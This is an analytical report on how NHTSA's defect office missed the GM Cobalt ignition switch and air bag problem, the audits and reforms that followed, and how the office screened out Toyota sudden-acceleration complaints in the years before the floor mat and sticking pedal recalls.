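ODI's Defects Assessment Division, which screens complaints, first noticed a pattern of complaints about air bags that did not open in early 2005. It followed up on the complaints, asked the special crash program for help and raised the matter with GM. In March 2007 an early warning analyst also referred the Cobalt's air bags for a closer look, and that September the division formally proposed an investigation. GM had said it saw no particular problem, but the division saw a pattern that similar cars did not have, according to an email quoted in *GM and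 NHTSA's "Magic Formula"* by Safety Research & Strategies, a longtime critic of NHTSA.

The proposal concerned frontal air bags in the 2003 to 2006 Cobalts and Ions. The division cited 29 complaints, 14 field reports and four fatal crashes, and it showed that warranty claims for the Cobalt's air bags were much higher than for comparable cars. It did not mention the ignition switch as a cause. The supporting documents sent to the panel did contain a clue, an interview with an owner who had brought up the special crash report and the position of the switch.

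ODI's managers and staff discussed the proposal on November 15, 2007, at a meeting of the Defects Assessment Panel, which the office's director chairs. According to staff who attended, the panel believed that the air bags had not opened because the drivers were not wearing seat belts and the cars had left the road. This was partly reasonable, because air bags are not supposed to open when a car bounces over rough ground, and both of the crashes that NHTSA's contractors had examined by then involved unbelted occupants and began with small collisions off the road. But ODI's staff later told the auditors that the decision was based on a flawed understanding of air bags.

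According to GM's slides from late 2013, the air bags had typically failed when a car went off the road or hit something small shortly before a larger impact. GM's engineers suspected that the rough ride threw the driver's knee against the keys or made a heavy key ring swing, turning the ignition off before the main collision. If they were right, leaving the road helped cause the failure, and the panel had treated a sign of the defect as an innocent explanation.

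NHTSA also had a reason to discount the "accessory" readings. Air bag systems store energy in capacitors so that they can still fire if a crash cuts the power. The agency's staff had learned this partly from older cars whose air bags could go off long after the engine was turned off. They assumed that the Cobalt's air bags would also keep working for up to a minute after losing power. Since many crashes cut the power, they did not consider this a likely reason for an air bag to fail. After the recall, NHTSA found GM service literature that supported this assumption. According to the law firm Foley & Lardner, NHTSA's own review identified the misunderstanding as a key failing.

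An air bag investigator made the other main argument against opening a case. He counted complaints about injury crashes in which the air bags had not deployed, and adjusted for the number of cars sold and their years on the road. The Cobalt's complaint rate was slightly above average, and several other cars had much higher rates. The screening division had compared the Cobalt with similar cars and seen a real difference, but it had also considered warranty claims, some of which were probably only about a warning light.

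A later analysis suggests that the investigator relied on the wrong data. In 2011 ODI compared 22 vehicles with possible air bag problems. The Cobalt ranked only fifteenth in owner complaints, so an investigator who looked only at those would have thought it was an ordinary car. But in manufacturers' reports, it ranked fourth in deaths and second in injuries.

The simplest way to settle the matter would have been to ask GM why the air bags might not open. Tim Murphy, who chaired the House hearing, asked Friedman whether anyone had done so. Friedman knew that NHTSA had raised its concerns with GM at a meeting, but he had no record of that specific question. He said the agency usually asks a carmaker such questions once it opens an investigation. ODI therefore needed a good theory of the defect before it would request the information most likely to help it form one. NHTSA's lawyers told the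 auditors that ODI could compel answers before opening an investigation, but three of ODI's eight advanced screeners didn't know this.

GM might not have answered NHTSA fully. It had offered little information or claimed legal privilege in response to some of the agency's inquiries, and NHTSA had not pushed back, according to Automotive Fleet's *Safety Team to Help NHTSA Improve Defect Probes* (2015). A formal investigation would have put more pressure on GM and given NHTSA's engineers a reason to test the car themselves.

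Joan Claybrook, a former head of NHTSA, criticized the panel for demanding a "trend" and pointed out that the law does not require one (*Statement by Joan Claybrook on the GM/NHTSA Cobalt Investigations*, 2014). Friedman acknowledged that NHTSA had sometimes opened an investigation after a single incident when the defect was obvious. The panel did not find this defect obvious, and without a trend its members saw no reason to investigate. They did not write down their reasons, so this account relies on what staff remembered years later and on the slides prepared for the meeting.

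### How NHTSA stopped watching the Cobalt

The panel still asked staff to watch for on-road crashes in which air bags clearly should have opened but did not. NHTSA's associate administrator for enforcement had missed the meeting, but he wrote to ODI's managers that, given the fatal crashes, this looked like an issue "to jump on". The monitoring went to the screener who had written the proposal. He left NHTSA in 2008, and the division's chief did not assign anyone else to it.

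NHTSA was already receiving the cases that the panel had asked for. In December 2007 an owner complained that the air bags in a 2006 Cobalt had not opened in an on-road frontal crash that injured the driver. Similar complaints about Ions followed in January and December 2008. NHTSA had also received one in January 2004, before the panel met, from an Ion driver whose air bags did not open in an on-road frontal crash at 60 miles per hour.

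In April 2009 the division's chief asked for a special crash investigation of another fatal Cobalt crash. The air bags had again not deployed, and the ignition was again in "accessory". Two ODI staff members looked at the findings in February 2010, but neither reported them. One said that screening for safety issues was not his job. The other, a screener, did not remember reading the findings and said he would have noted only problems in his own area of engines, powertrains and speed control.

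New complaints that month led a screener to consider reviving the 2007 proposal. The air bag investigator updated his figures and found that the rate of complaints about the Cobalt had fallen by nearly half, and the screener dropped the idea. GM's figures show a similar decline in failed air bags as the cars got older. But nobody had repaired the switches in the cars on the road, so the decline was not evidence that those cars had become safe.

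By 2012, ODI was not reading some of GM's reports. ODI uses a statistical program to pick out the field reports that deserve attention, and the program could not open .docx files, the standard Microsoft Word format. GM began sending most of its documents in that format in the second quarter of 2012, although it was not one of the seven formats that ODI's instructions allowed. Between then and the end of 2013, ODI received 13 field reports on Cobalt air bags that the auditors thought might involve the switch. Staff read one of them before the recall and did not notice until afterward that the program had been skipping files. These reports came too late to explain the years of delay, but they might have shortened the last part of it, when GM already had good evidence and had not told the agency.

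Few owner complaints got past the first review either. From early 2013, when ODI began requiring written reasons, until the recall, it received 926 complaints about the recalled models. The employee who first reviewed them forwarded 27, or 3 percent. At his usual rate of about 10 percent, he would have forwarded about 93. He gave low priority to engine trouble and set aside complaints that he thought an existing recall already covered. GM had recalled the Cobalt for its power steering in 2010, so that second practice may explain part of the difference.

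Eleven of the 27 complaints involved frontal air bags that had not opened. The more experienced screeners set all eleven aside as showing "no actionable trend" or "minimal hazard". One was about a 2007 Ion that hit another vehicle in 2013, fracturing the driver's eye socket. By then it should have been possible to connect such a crash with the trooper's report from six years earlier, but the people reading the complaints did not know the report existed.

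### One screener and 330 complaints a day

NHTSA received nearly 78,000 complaints in 2014, about 330 per working day. One employee read them all and decided which ones to pass on. He spent half of each day on other work, which left him at most about 45 seconds per complaint. ODI had no written guidance for him, so he relied on experience. He gave priority to failures that happen suddenly and with little warning, and he automatically passed on most complaints about seat belts and air bags that did not deploy. The division's chief called his own oversight of this work "minimal".

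ODI adopted this arrangement only in October 2010, so it cannot be the reason that screeners missed the early complaints or that the panel voted as it did. The auditors' description applies best to the last few years before the recall, but some of the problems they found, including the lack of training, had probably existed for longer.

Eight advanced screeners examined the complaints that got through. ODI encouraged them to search the whole database for similar cases, but four said they did not always do so, in some cases because it took too long. Three who handled air bag complaints had no training in air bags. One of them had joined the office to review child seats and moved to air bags in 2008 with no background in engineering or cars. ODI budgeted about $170 per employee for training for 2015, compared with roughly $4,500 at the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates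 transport accidents.

Screeners also had to guess what their managers would accept. Their division chief wanted them to find a defect's root cause before proposing an investigation, but ODI's director thought this unnecessary and wanted them to focus on the danger. One screener told the auditors that he went by his "gut feeling" about whether the office would be interested in an issue. Another proposed only the cases most likely to be accepted, because a rejected proposal was wasted work. A third decided not to propose an investigation of hoods that flew open on moving cars, because earlier proposals about hood latches had been unsuccessful.

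The managers had their own reasons to be selective. One of ODI's investigative chiefs worried that carmakers would take the office less seriously if it kept opening investigations that didn't lead to recalls. About 70 percent of the investigations it opened in 2011 and 2012 did lead to recalls, a rate so high that ODI was probably turning away cases it should have looked at. A proposal to investigate the Cobalt's air bags would have seemed unlikely to lead to a recall, because the cause was unknown and the complaint rate was near the average.

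To improve the odds, screeners tried to do some of the investigating themselves. One froze a brake part to see how ice affected it. Another sniffed the inside of a vehicle for exhaust and smelled none, but ODI's investigators later measured enough carbon monoxide there to cause headaches and nausea. This work took time away from reading complaints, and the screeners had neither the equipment nor the carmakers' data to do it well.

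The GM recall did not immediately change what NHTSA treated as a hazard. In June 2014 a screener proposed investigating cars that suddenly lost their power steering, a problem that had drawn more than 1,000 complaints to NHTSA by that November. In July another screener proposed investigating cars that intermittently lost electrical power, and the faulty part was already known. The director of NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation turned down both proposals because he thought the danger was minimal.

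Mark Rosekind, who took over NHTSA after the recall, blamed a shortage of staff. "You have too many complaints and not enough people," he said in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Defects at the agency that regulates car safety* (2015). The agency's vehicle safety budget had just fallen from $134 million to $130 million. More screeners would have helped with the daily complaints. But two people had read the trooper's report, and two had looked at the 2009 crash, without drawing the conclusion or passing it on. More staff with the same training and narrow assignments might have missed it too.

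Friedman put much of the blame on GM. He said the company had never told NHTSA that it had changed the switch, discussed the air bag software with its suppliers, or connected the switch to the air bags. He thought any of these disclosures would have changed what the agency did. Republican staff on the House Energy and Commerce Committee replied in *Committee Report Details NHTSA Failures in GM Ignition Switch Recall* (2014) that NHTSA had ample information by 2007 and that its failure to explore the theory was "inexcusable". The staff had political reasons to be hard on the agency, but the auditors later confirmed their main facts. NHTSA could not have known about the new switch, and knowing would have made the case much easier to prove, but the agency could have opened an investigation without that knowledge.

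### The reforms and their results

On June 5, 2015, two weeks before the audit came out, the U.S. Department of Transportation's *U.S. Transportation Secretary Foxx Announces Formation of New NHTSA Safety Teams* (2015) introduced NHTSA's reform plan and a team of three outside experts to help carry it out. The auditors then made 17 recommendations. Six concerned the information that makers and owners send in, eight how staff screen and analyze it, and three the decision to investigate. NHTSA accepted all of them and promised to complete them by June 30, 2016. Rosekind told senators that the agency had identified 44 improvements of its own, according to Safety Research & Strategies' *Inspector Agrees with SRS* (2015).

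NHTSA missed the deadline, but by November 2016 it had completed 12 of the 17 recommendations, according to a letter to the Senate from the DOT Office of Inspector General (2016). Four of the other five concerned early warning data, including ODI's use of statistics, which the auditors had criticized. The fifth was a quality check on complaint screening. Several of the changes would have made a difference in the GM case.

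| What went wrong with the GM reports | What NHTSA changed | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody took over the watch on the Cobalt when the screener left | The division chief must reassign any issue under watch when a screener leaves | Auditors accepted the change in June 2016 |
| ODI did not review the 2007 crash report | Screeners must consult crash investigations, and that program's staff attend every panel meeting | Auditors accepted the screening rule in June 2016 |
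| The panel left no written reasons | ODI takes minutes at every panel meeting | Minutes were missing or incomplete for 11 of 66 proposals from 2013 and 2014 |
| Managers disagreed on how much evidence an investigation needed | A grid ranks issues by severity and frequency | Auditors accepted it in January 2016, but in 2023 they found that NHTSA was not fully using it |
| Owners could not attach a police report or photograph | The website accepts up to five documents | Auditors accepted the change in September 2015 |

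NHTSA's record with earlier promises gave reason for doubt. In 2011, after the Toyota recalls, the inspector general made ten recommendations to ODI, which adopted new procedures in response. The DOT Office of Inspector General's *Additional Efforts Are Needed To Ensure NHTSA's Full Implementation* (2016) found that staff often did not follow them. For 18 of the 43 issues that screeners wrote up in 2013, the case system had no record of the earlier work. ODI had created a checklist for documenting evidence, but investigators used it in only 4 of 42 investigations. Staff did generally record the complaints behind each case, as asked.

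ODI's new software also took time. GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that ODI had no overall schedule for adapting the software it was installing to manage defect data. ODI officials said they saw adapting it as continuous work, with staff asking for changes as they learned to use it.

Screeners now seem to look closely at a much larger share of complaints. NHTSA judged that about 43 percent of those it received in 2019 needed a closer look, while in 2014 the first screener forwarded 10 percent. The two figures may not measure exactly the same step, but the difference is too large for that to explain all of it.

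Yet the number of investigations ODI opened fell from 123 in 2008 to 68 in 2014 and 34 in 2018, according to Safety Research & Strategies' *With Rosekind Gone, NHTSA Retreats*. The firm suspects that ODI has moved much of its work into informal inquiries that never become public. If so, ODI's work has declined less than these figures suggest, but outsiders cannot check what the agency decided or why, which was also a problem with the 2007 panel.

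The early warning codes are still under review. In a 2021 infrastructure law, Congress told NHTSA to work out how to make this data more useful. NHTSA responded with a report that set out new reporting requirements alongside the current ones.

A 2026 case involves another GM part that can leave a driver without power. In 2025, GM recalled nearly 600,000 trucks and SUVs because their L87 engines could fail, in many cases while the vehicle was moving. Owners then complained that engines were failing even after the recall work. NHTSA opened an investigation in 2026 and upgraded it to an engineering analysis the same year, according to S&P Global. The agency had received 499 complaints, and GM had nearly 7,000 about vehicles that had already been through the recall.

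## How Toyota complaints were excluded before they were counted

NHTSA gave most of the GM complaints little attention, while its staff studied the Toyota complaints closely and interviewed hundreds of the owners. But in each Toyota inquiry, the staff also decided which complaints were relevant, and they had usually excluded most of them before asking whether there were enough to suggest a defect. Their approach to such complaints dated from the Audi 5000 cases of the 1980s.

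### The Audi 5000 and the 1989 study

In the mid-1980s, Audi 5000 owners told NHTSA that their cars had suddenly accelerated from a standstill and that the brakes had not stopped them. ODI calculated 556 complaints per 100,000 cars, compared with an average of 28 for all makes, according to National Academies Press' *Review of National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Initiatives on Unintended Acceleration*. Publicity probably raised the Audi figure, since CBS's *60 Minutes* had broadcast "Out of Control," a segment about the car, in 1986. But Volkswagen, which imported Audis, had already recalled the car in 1982 and 1983 to change its pedals, and complaints had continued at a high rate.

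NHTSA asked the Transportation Systems Center, a research group within its parent department, to find the cause. The center's engineers could not think of any way for the throttle and brakes to fail at the same moment without leaving physical evidence. They concluded that drivers were pressing the accelerator by mistake.

The engineers still had to explain why Audi drivers pressed the wrong pedal about 20 times as often as other drivers. They pointed out that Audi's seat and pedal layout differed from that of American cars, and that many of the drivers had not owned their Audis for long. They also suspected a faulty electronic idle-speed control, which sometimes made the engine surge. The surges were too weak to explain the crashes, but they might have startled some drivers into pressing the wrong pedal. A defect in the car may therefore have contributed to crashes that the engineers attributed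 to drivers.

The center then did a broader study for NHTSA, John Pollard and E. Donald Sussman's *An Examination of Sudden Acceleration* (1989), often called the Silver Book. They examined ten models and tested cruise control units for months under changing temperatures, power supplies and electromagnetic interference. The study covered only "sudden acceleration", defined as a high-power acceleration from a standstill or very low speed in which the brakes seem not to work. If there was no evidence of a sticking throttle or a cruise control fault, they wrote, "the inescapable conclusion" was that the driver had pressed the accelerator. NHTSA quoted this passage in the Federal Register in 2003 when it turned down the first of the Toyota petitions.

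Evidence from the 1990s supports Pollard and Sussman. Carmakers began fitting interlocks that prevent a driver from shifting out of park without pressing the brake, and reports of runaway cars in parking lots and driveways fell substantially. An interlock does not affect the throttle, so the drop is good evidence that many of the earlier drivers had pressed the accelerator instead of the brake.

Cars also changed in those years, so the study's test results no longer applied and ODI stopped citing them. But it kept using the study's description of pedal misapplication to sort new complaints. This was riskier with electronic throttles because a brief electronic fault might leave no trace, whereas an inspector can find a frayed cable or a broken spring after a crash. ODI's other argument still held because the brakes remained independent of the throttle, so the driver should have been able to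 stop the car even if the electronics had opened the throttle. The case against an electronic cause therefore depended heavily on the brakes.

### Two inquiries with 37 complaints

In late 2009, the Los Angeles Times' *Runaway Toyota cases ignored* reported that NHTSA had excluded whole categories of complaints from its Toyota inquiries, six of which had ended without a recall. It excluded complaints in which drivers said the brakes had not stopped the car, the incident lasted more than a few seconds, or the owner could not suggest a cause. The newspaper found more than 1,000 reports of sudden acceleration from Toyota and Lexus owners since 2001. It concluded that NHTSA had closed at least five of the inquiries partly because so few complaints remained after the exclusions.

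| Inquiry | Complaints considered | Complaints counted at the end | How ODI treated the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003, Lexus GS and LS | 36 in the petition, 60 in ODI's wider search | Probably 1 | Found that Lexus had about the same complaint rate as Cadillac and Lincoln |
| 2004, Camry, Solara and Lexus ES300 | About 260 in NHTSA's database, plus Toyota's | 20 | Judged them unrelated to the throttle or too unclear |
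| 2005, Camry, Solara and Lexus ES | 1,172 in the petition | 1, according to the Los Angeles Times | Divided them by car, type of throttle and what the driver said about the brakes |
| 2006, Camry and Solara | The petitioner's own, plus those reviewed in 2005 | 1 | Relied on the 2005 review |
| 2008, Tacoma | 97 to NHTSA and 446 to Toyota | 62, according to the Los Angeles Times | Attributed most to normal operation, floor mats or drivers pressing both pedals |
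| 2009, Lexus ES350 and ES300 | 10 that the petitioner thought floor mats could not explain | None of the 10 | Attributed six to floor mats and set aside four |

The newspaper's most striking example was a 2003 Lexus inquiry in which NHTSA "threw out all but one of 37" complaints. The newspaper also quoted NHTSA as having found "no data indicating the existence of a defect trend", a phrase from the agency's summary of a 2003 petition by Peter Boddaert, the owner of a 1999 Lexus. CarComplaints.com reprints the summary under the heading *Vehicle Speed Control*. NHTSA's 2011 report on Toyota's throttles gave a similar figure for a different inquiry, acknowledging that ODI had set aside 34 of 37 complaints cited in a 2004 petition by Carol Mathews, a nurse whose 2002 Lexus had hit a tree.

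Boddaert cited 36 complaints, and the newspaper presumably added his own. NHTSA described no sorting of individual complaints in its Federal Register notice, so "threw out" is a misleading description of what ODI did with them. ODI widened the search from throttle linkages to every kind of speed control problem, which raised the Lexus total from 7 to 60. It then compared complaints per 100,000 cars and got 10.0 for Lexus, 8.7 for Cadillac and 10.6 for Lincoln. This was a reasonable way to find out whether Lexus stood out from similar makes, but it could not show whether any of the 60 cars had a defect. ODI listed no interviews with the owners of those cars apart from Boddaert.

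### The 2004 definition

Toyota redesigned the Camry for 2002 with an electronic throttle, and in late 2003 an ODI engineer listed 38 complaints that might involve the throttle. *Toyota Sudden Unintended Acceleration* (Kane, Liberman and colleagues, 2010) describes a Camry owner in Pasadena whose car sped backward into a palm tree in March 2003. That July, an NHTSA investigator emailed her that the agency was preparing an investigation. Four months later she wrote to ask what had become of it, and apparently never heard from the investigators again.

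Mathews's petition arrived in early 2004. ODI set aside 34 of the complaints she cited because it considered them minor problems with how the car drove, such as a brief hesitation, but it opened an investigation that March. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2004), the closing record, ODI defined the defect as an engine that sped up, or failed to slow down, when the driver was not pressing the accelerator and "where the brake system functioned normally". This definition excluded complaints from owners who said the brakes had not stopped the car, regardless of what the throttle had done.

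The Los Angeles Times traced this rule to a March 2004 memorandum in which NHTSA took the position that brakes would always overcome the engine. The memorandum may be the "complaint update" of March 23 listed in *Toyota Preliminary Evaluation PE04021*, a list of the case's documents. If so, NHTSA adopted the rule within three weeks of opening the case, before Toyota had sent any data. Toyota also left five categories of complaints out of its submission, including those in which the brakes had not controlled the engine, and it excluded events of "a long duration", meaning more than a few seconds.

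ODI found about 260 complaints in its own database and judged that 84 of them concerned the transmission, brakes or other systems. It interviewed people about 113 of the rest. It decided that a throttle failure could not fully explain 62 of these, that 37 were too unclear to judge, and that 14 described the defect. Six more came from Toyota's files, for a total of 20. ODI did not explain what it did with the other 60 or so complaints in its database.

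The owners in the 20 cases had all experienced at least three surges, which lasted about five seconds, and their brakes had worked. This favored mild cases, because a driver who hits a wall usually has only one incident to report. Most of the 37 unclear complaints described a single incident, and 21 involved crashes. In one, a car drove off the fourth floor of a parking garage, killing both people inside. ODI had reason to be unsure about these cases, since many of the drivers could not remember where their right foot had been. But the summary on the first page of the record lists two crashes and no deaths, and the garage crash appears only on the last page.

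The Los Angeles Times contrasted the 20 with more than 400 reports of sudden acceleration in the same models. That comparison probably exaggerates how much ODI excluded, because the 400 appear to include all of the roughly 260 reports in NHTSA's database, and 84 of those 260 were not about sudden acceleration.

### The petition with 1,172 complaints

The largest petition came from Jordan Ziprin, a retired labor lawyer in Phoenix. In July 2005 his 2002 Camry sped backward out of a driveway and hit a utility box. He could not recall whether he had pressed the brake but was sure he had not pressed the accelerator. He sent NHTSA 1,172 complaints from its own database.

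Many complaints concerned only the brakes, or cars with cable-operated throttles, so ODI narrowed them to 432 about the throttle in the Camry, Solara and Lexus ES. NHTSA's denial in the Federal Register (2006) divides the 432 into three groups and gives a separate reason for discounting each. In 171 complaints, the driver had pressed the accelerator, felt nothing for a few seconds, pressed harder and then got more power than expected. ODI set these aside because the driver had meant to accelerate and none involved a crash. In another 93, the brakes had reportedly not worked, which would have required two systems to fail at once. The last 168 resembled Ziprin's own case, in which a car had accelerated from low speed in a tight space and crashed. ODI interviewed 110 of these owners and learned that mechanics had inspected most of the cars without finding a fault. It decided that the 168 had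 "ambiguous significance" and left them out of its closing record.

Toyota wanted to exclude complaints based on the words owners used. It argued that drivers who wrote that the car "accelerated" had a different problem from those who wrote that it "surged" or "lurched". ODI instead sorted the complaints by what the driver had done with the pedals. This was better because few owners would choose carefully between those verbs.

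ODI also argued that the complaint rates were ordinary. Complaints about ineffective brakes came to 4.9 per 100,000 cars and those in the ambiguous group to 8.8, while two other throttle investigations then under way had rates of 230 and 685. Splitting the complaints into groups lowered each rate, but all 432 together would have come to only about 23 per 100,000, so Ziprin's complaints were weak statistical evidence however ODI grouped them.

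Leaving the 168 complaints out of the record is harder to defend. ODI had done much of the work of an investigation and still did not know what had happened in these cars, yet anyone who later read the closing record would not have learned that the complaints existed. ODI could have kept them in the record and still denied the petition. When NHTSA denied a later petition about the Toyota Corolla, it acknowledged that 149 of the 163 complaints cited were within the petition's scope.

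### Floor mats in the Tacoma inquiry

In January 2008 William Kronholm's Toyota Tacoma pickup lurched out of his control twice in two hours. He searched NHTSA's database and found that the Tacoma had 32 times as many complaints of sudden acceleration as any other pickup. Toyota blamed the complaints on "media and Internet exposure". The Los Angeles Times reported that NHTSA then reduced a list of more than 450 complaints to 62 and closed the case.

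NHTSA's notice in the Federal Register (2008) suggests that the 62 complaints were the ones NHTSA could not explain, though the notice does not give that number. ODI read a sample of Toyota's complaints and estimated that it could not explain about 40 of those concerning 2006 and 2007 trucks, an estimate it planned to enter in the closing record. It also could not explain 26 of the complaints NHTSA had received directly. Adding most of those 26 to the 40 gives about 62.

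Many of ODI's explanations were plausible. For example, the truck could creep forward when the air conditioning came on, and its engine could race on hills under cruise control. But the 26 unexplained complaints included 13 crashes. ODI discounted them partly because no owner had reported a failed part, a warning light or a stored fault code, which was a lot to expect of owners.

ODI did find a real hazard in the Tacoma complaints. It concluded that floor mats had probably interfered with the accelerator in 14 cases, including four crashes and three injuries. But Kronholm had asked about the electronic throttle, so ODI classed the 14 cases as unrelated to it and said it would keep watching for floor mat problems in its regular screening. ODI had opened the 2007 Lexus floor mat investigation with fewer complaints, but it did not open one for the Tacoma because the petition had not asked about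 floor mats. Toyota did not recall the truck for trapped pedals until October 2009.

### NHTSA's defense

In its 2011 report, NHTSA defended its handling of the petitions. ODI had met with the petitioners, inspected their cars and interviewed hundreds of other drivers. It had also requested data from Toyota and met with its engineers, who demonstrated in 2004 how the throttle responded when parts failed. The throttle system had duplicate sensors and two processors. If it detected a fault, it was supposed to turn on a warning light, store a code and limit the engine's power.

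ODI found no sign of this in its 149 interviews for the 2004 investigation, and no failed part or stored code in the cars it inspected. Some owners had kept driving the same car for long periods without another incident. NHTSA also argued that each new inquiry attracted publicity and more complaints, which the next petitioner could cite as evidence of a defect.

The agency told the Los Angeles Times that staff read every complaint within one business day and kept reviewing the excluded ones for other problems. The Tacoma mats are a reason to doubt how well this worked. But ODI started two inquiries itself with very few complaints, which suggests it was not generally reluctant to investigate Toyota.

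Kane and colleagues, who acknowledged that lawyers had sponsored some of their research, accused NHTSA of an institutional bias toward blaming drivers. They also criticized the agency for accepting Toyota's claim that the car's diagnostics would catch any electronic failure. If that claim was wrong, a car with no stored fault codes could still have had an electronic failure.

The 2006 inquiry included a complaint backed by stored fault codes. William Jeffers, of North Carolina, told NHTSA that his new Camry had surged six to eight times in seven months. A dealer found two codes for the throttle actuator, the motorized part that controls airflow into the engine, and replaced the actuator. A month later the car leaped forward three or four car lengths with its warning light on. The dealer found more codes and adjusted an electrical connector on the new part.

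According to the Federal Register (2007), ODI had the old actuator tested at a facility owned by the actuator's manufacturer, which reported no problem. The manufacturer had an interest in that result, and the test could not rule out a fault in the wiring or the connector, which might explain why the trouble continued with a new actuator. ODI had inspected the car before the repair and the worst surge, and it mentioned no second inspection. It reasoned that the system would have cut engine power within a second of detecting a fault. The agency wrote that it did not doubt Jeffers's experiences but lacked evidence of a defect. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2007) lists his single complaint beside 3,546 warranty replacements of the same part, although most of those were probably for problems such as hesitation or stalling.

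### When brakes do not overcome the engine

NHTSA's rule about brakes was right for a car starting from rest. When ODI tested Jeffers's Camry, 25 to 30 pounds of force on the brake pedal held it still at full throttle. But NHTSA's engineers found in 2008 that a moving Lexus ES350 with its throttle wide open took more than 150 pounds of force to stop, instead of the usual 30, and more than 1,000 feet, instead of less than 200 (NHTSA, *Denial of Motor Vehicle Defect Petition*, 2009).

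The difference is due partly to how the brakes get their power. A booster uses vacuum from the engine to multiply the force of the driver's foot, and the engine produces less vacuum when the throttle is open. The booster stores enough for one full press of the pedal. If the driver keeps releasing the pedal and pressing it again, as people do when a car isn't slowing, the reserve is gone after a few tries. At high speed the brakes can also overheat and lose their grip.

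In February 2009, Jeffrey Pepski's Lexus sped up from 60 to more than 80 miles per hour, and with both feet on the brake he could slow it only to 40 or 45. The surge lasted up to two miles, and by the end the brakes were smoking. Toyota blamed the floor mat, and NHTSA agreed that a mat had probably trapped the pedal. Pepski's was the original carpet mat, which the 2007 recall of accessory mats had not covered. He filed his petition with NHTSA in March, five months before the fatal crash near San Diego. NHTSA denied it that October, mainly because Toyota had by then announced a much larger recall.

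By 2011 NHTSA had a more careful rule for claims of ineffective brakes. It found them credible if the car had been moving at medium or high speed and the driver had pumped the pedal, or if the driver had braked repeatedly during a long high-speed event. It still rejected them when a car accelerated suddenly in a parking lot. The 2004 rule made no such distinction and excluded the highway cases in which the driver was most likely to be right.

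It is less clear that the rule excluded many complaints about stuck pedals in 2004. In denying Pepski's petition, NHTSA wrote that it had begun the 2004 investigation with 37 complaints, probably a different set from Mathews's, and had excluded 26 as long events in which the brakes had no effect. When ODI reread the 26, only two concerned the Lexus ES300, and neither fit that description. Both drivers had been pulling into parking spaces, and one had hit a tree with a foot on the brake, much as Mathews had. At least 19 of the 26 involved crashes, which also suggests that they happened in parking lots, because NHTSA later found that 72 percent of low-speed complaints about Camrys with electronic throttles involved a crash, compared with 16 percent at high speed. NHTSA had probably mislabeled most of the 26 as long events. Nobody can make the same check on the long events that Toyota removed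 from its own files, because how many it removed is unknown.

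## The floor mat and sticking pedal defects Toyota recalled

A floor mat that traps the accelerator causes the kind of long, fast event that NHTSA had excluded from its 2004 inquiry. The Lexus ES350's accelerator was one rigid piece of plastic whose tip touched the floor when fully pressed. Lexus dealers sold a thick rubber "all-weather" mat with deep grooves for the car. If the mat wasn't fastened to its two hooks, it could slide forward until the edge of the pedal caught in a groove and stayed there. Many owners had laid the rubber mat over the carpet one, and the hooks were too short to hold both. The mat carried a warning against this, but very few of the owners interviewed could find or read it, according to NHTSA's report on its tests of the car, *2007 Lexus ES-350 Unintended Acceleration*.

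The friction in the sticking pedals came from a plastic part inside the assembly. A mat usually held the pedal at or near full throttle, but a sticking pedal generally left the engine at lower power. Some owners noticed only that the pedal felt stiff.

### Five complaints about a new Lexus

The 2007 ES350 had been on sale in the United States for a few months when NHTSA opened its inquiry in March 2007. NHTSA (2007) told Toyota in a letter that ODI had received ten complaints and linked five to the mat. Of the other five, one involved another company's mat, one came from an owner who had not answered ODI's calls, and staff were still checking three. The investigator had already interviewed one driver on March 12, 17 days before the inquiry opened, according to *Complainant Interview, Vehicle and Site Inspection* (Yon, 2007).

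A few complaints were enough for ODI to act because the drivers' accounts fit the mechanism. The mat could trap the pedal only when the pedal was close to the floor, so the driver must have pressed it hard on purpose, perhaps to merge or pass, and would probably remember doing so. The Lexus owners did remember, and NHTSA later wrote that many of their reports were unlike any other report of unintended acceleration it had received.

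The length of the incidents also helped. Some drivers traveled for miles at more than 90 miles per hour, so they had time to try several ways of stopping and to remember what had failed. Several said pressing the engine button did nothing. They were right, though their reports could have been mistaken for signs of panic or a second electronic failure. While the car was moving, the driver had to hold the button down for three seconds, and the owner's manual did not mention this. Others could not find neutral, and NHTSA's testers agreed that its position was not obvious. According to NHTSA, investigators also found loose mats in most of the cars and overheated brakes in the two they had inspected by August.

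NHTSA surveyed 1,986 owners of the car to find out how common the problem was. Of the 600 who replied, 59 had experienced unintended acceleration, 35 of them in cars with the rubber mats. Even if none of the owners who didn't reply had experienced it, those 35 were about one in 57 of the owners surveyed. By August NHTSA had received 17 complaints, or about one for every 5,800 of the roughly 98,000 cars. Some of the 35 incidents were probably minor, but the comparison suggests that only a very small share of affected owners had complained to the agency.

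According to *Vehicle Speed Control*, ODI stopped counting the only owner complaint in the 2008 Sienna minivan inquiry because that van did not have the suspect trim panel. That left a single field report, but the inquiry continued because investigators had already found a van with the panel's retaining clip missing. The Sienna had no electronic throttle, so nobody needed to settle the argument about electronics first.

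Toyota had known about the problem with the Sienna's panel since factory testing, when a panel with no clip trapped the accelerator of an early 2004 model. Toyota began checking every van for the clip, and in June 2003 it redesigned the panel so that it would not trap the pedal even if the clip was missing. It did not replace the panels in vans it had already sold. After a meeting with NHTSA in October 2008, Toyota offered owners the redesigned panel in what it called a "safety improvement campaign". NHTSA counts the campaign as a recall, but recorded that Toyota was not conducting it under the federal safety law.

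In another 2008 case, ODI had 12 complaints about WeatherTech floor mats in 11 models from several carmakers. No combination of car and mat had more than one complaint, and nobody had crashed, so ODI closed the case that October without taking action. It had grouped the complaints by mat. Grouping them by pedal design might have raised a useful question, since four of the 11 models were Toyotas, including the Camry, although four is too few to prove anything.

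### Why the 2007 recall left the pedals alone

Toyota at first denied that the ES350 or its mat had a safety defect, and offered clearer labels and a letter to owners. In July 2007, a Camry traveled about eight miles on a California interstate at more than 100 miles per hour, then hit two vehicles and killed a person in one of them. NHTSA upgraded the case in August and asked for a recall. In September, Toyota agreed to replace 55,000 rubber mats with a design much less likely to trap the pedal, even when loose. It also planned to write to about 750,000 owners, because it did not know which of them had the mats.

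NHTSA accepted this because its engineers had found that a properly fastened mat could not reach the pedal. Loose mats could also be dangerous in other makes of car, and the agency issued a general warning about them. But the engineers had also reported that the ES350's rigid pedal caught easily in the mat, so they already had some evidence that the pedal was part of the problem.

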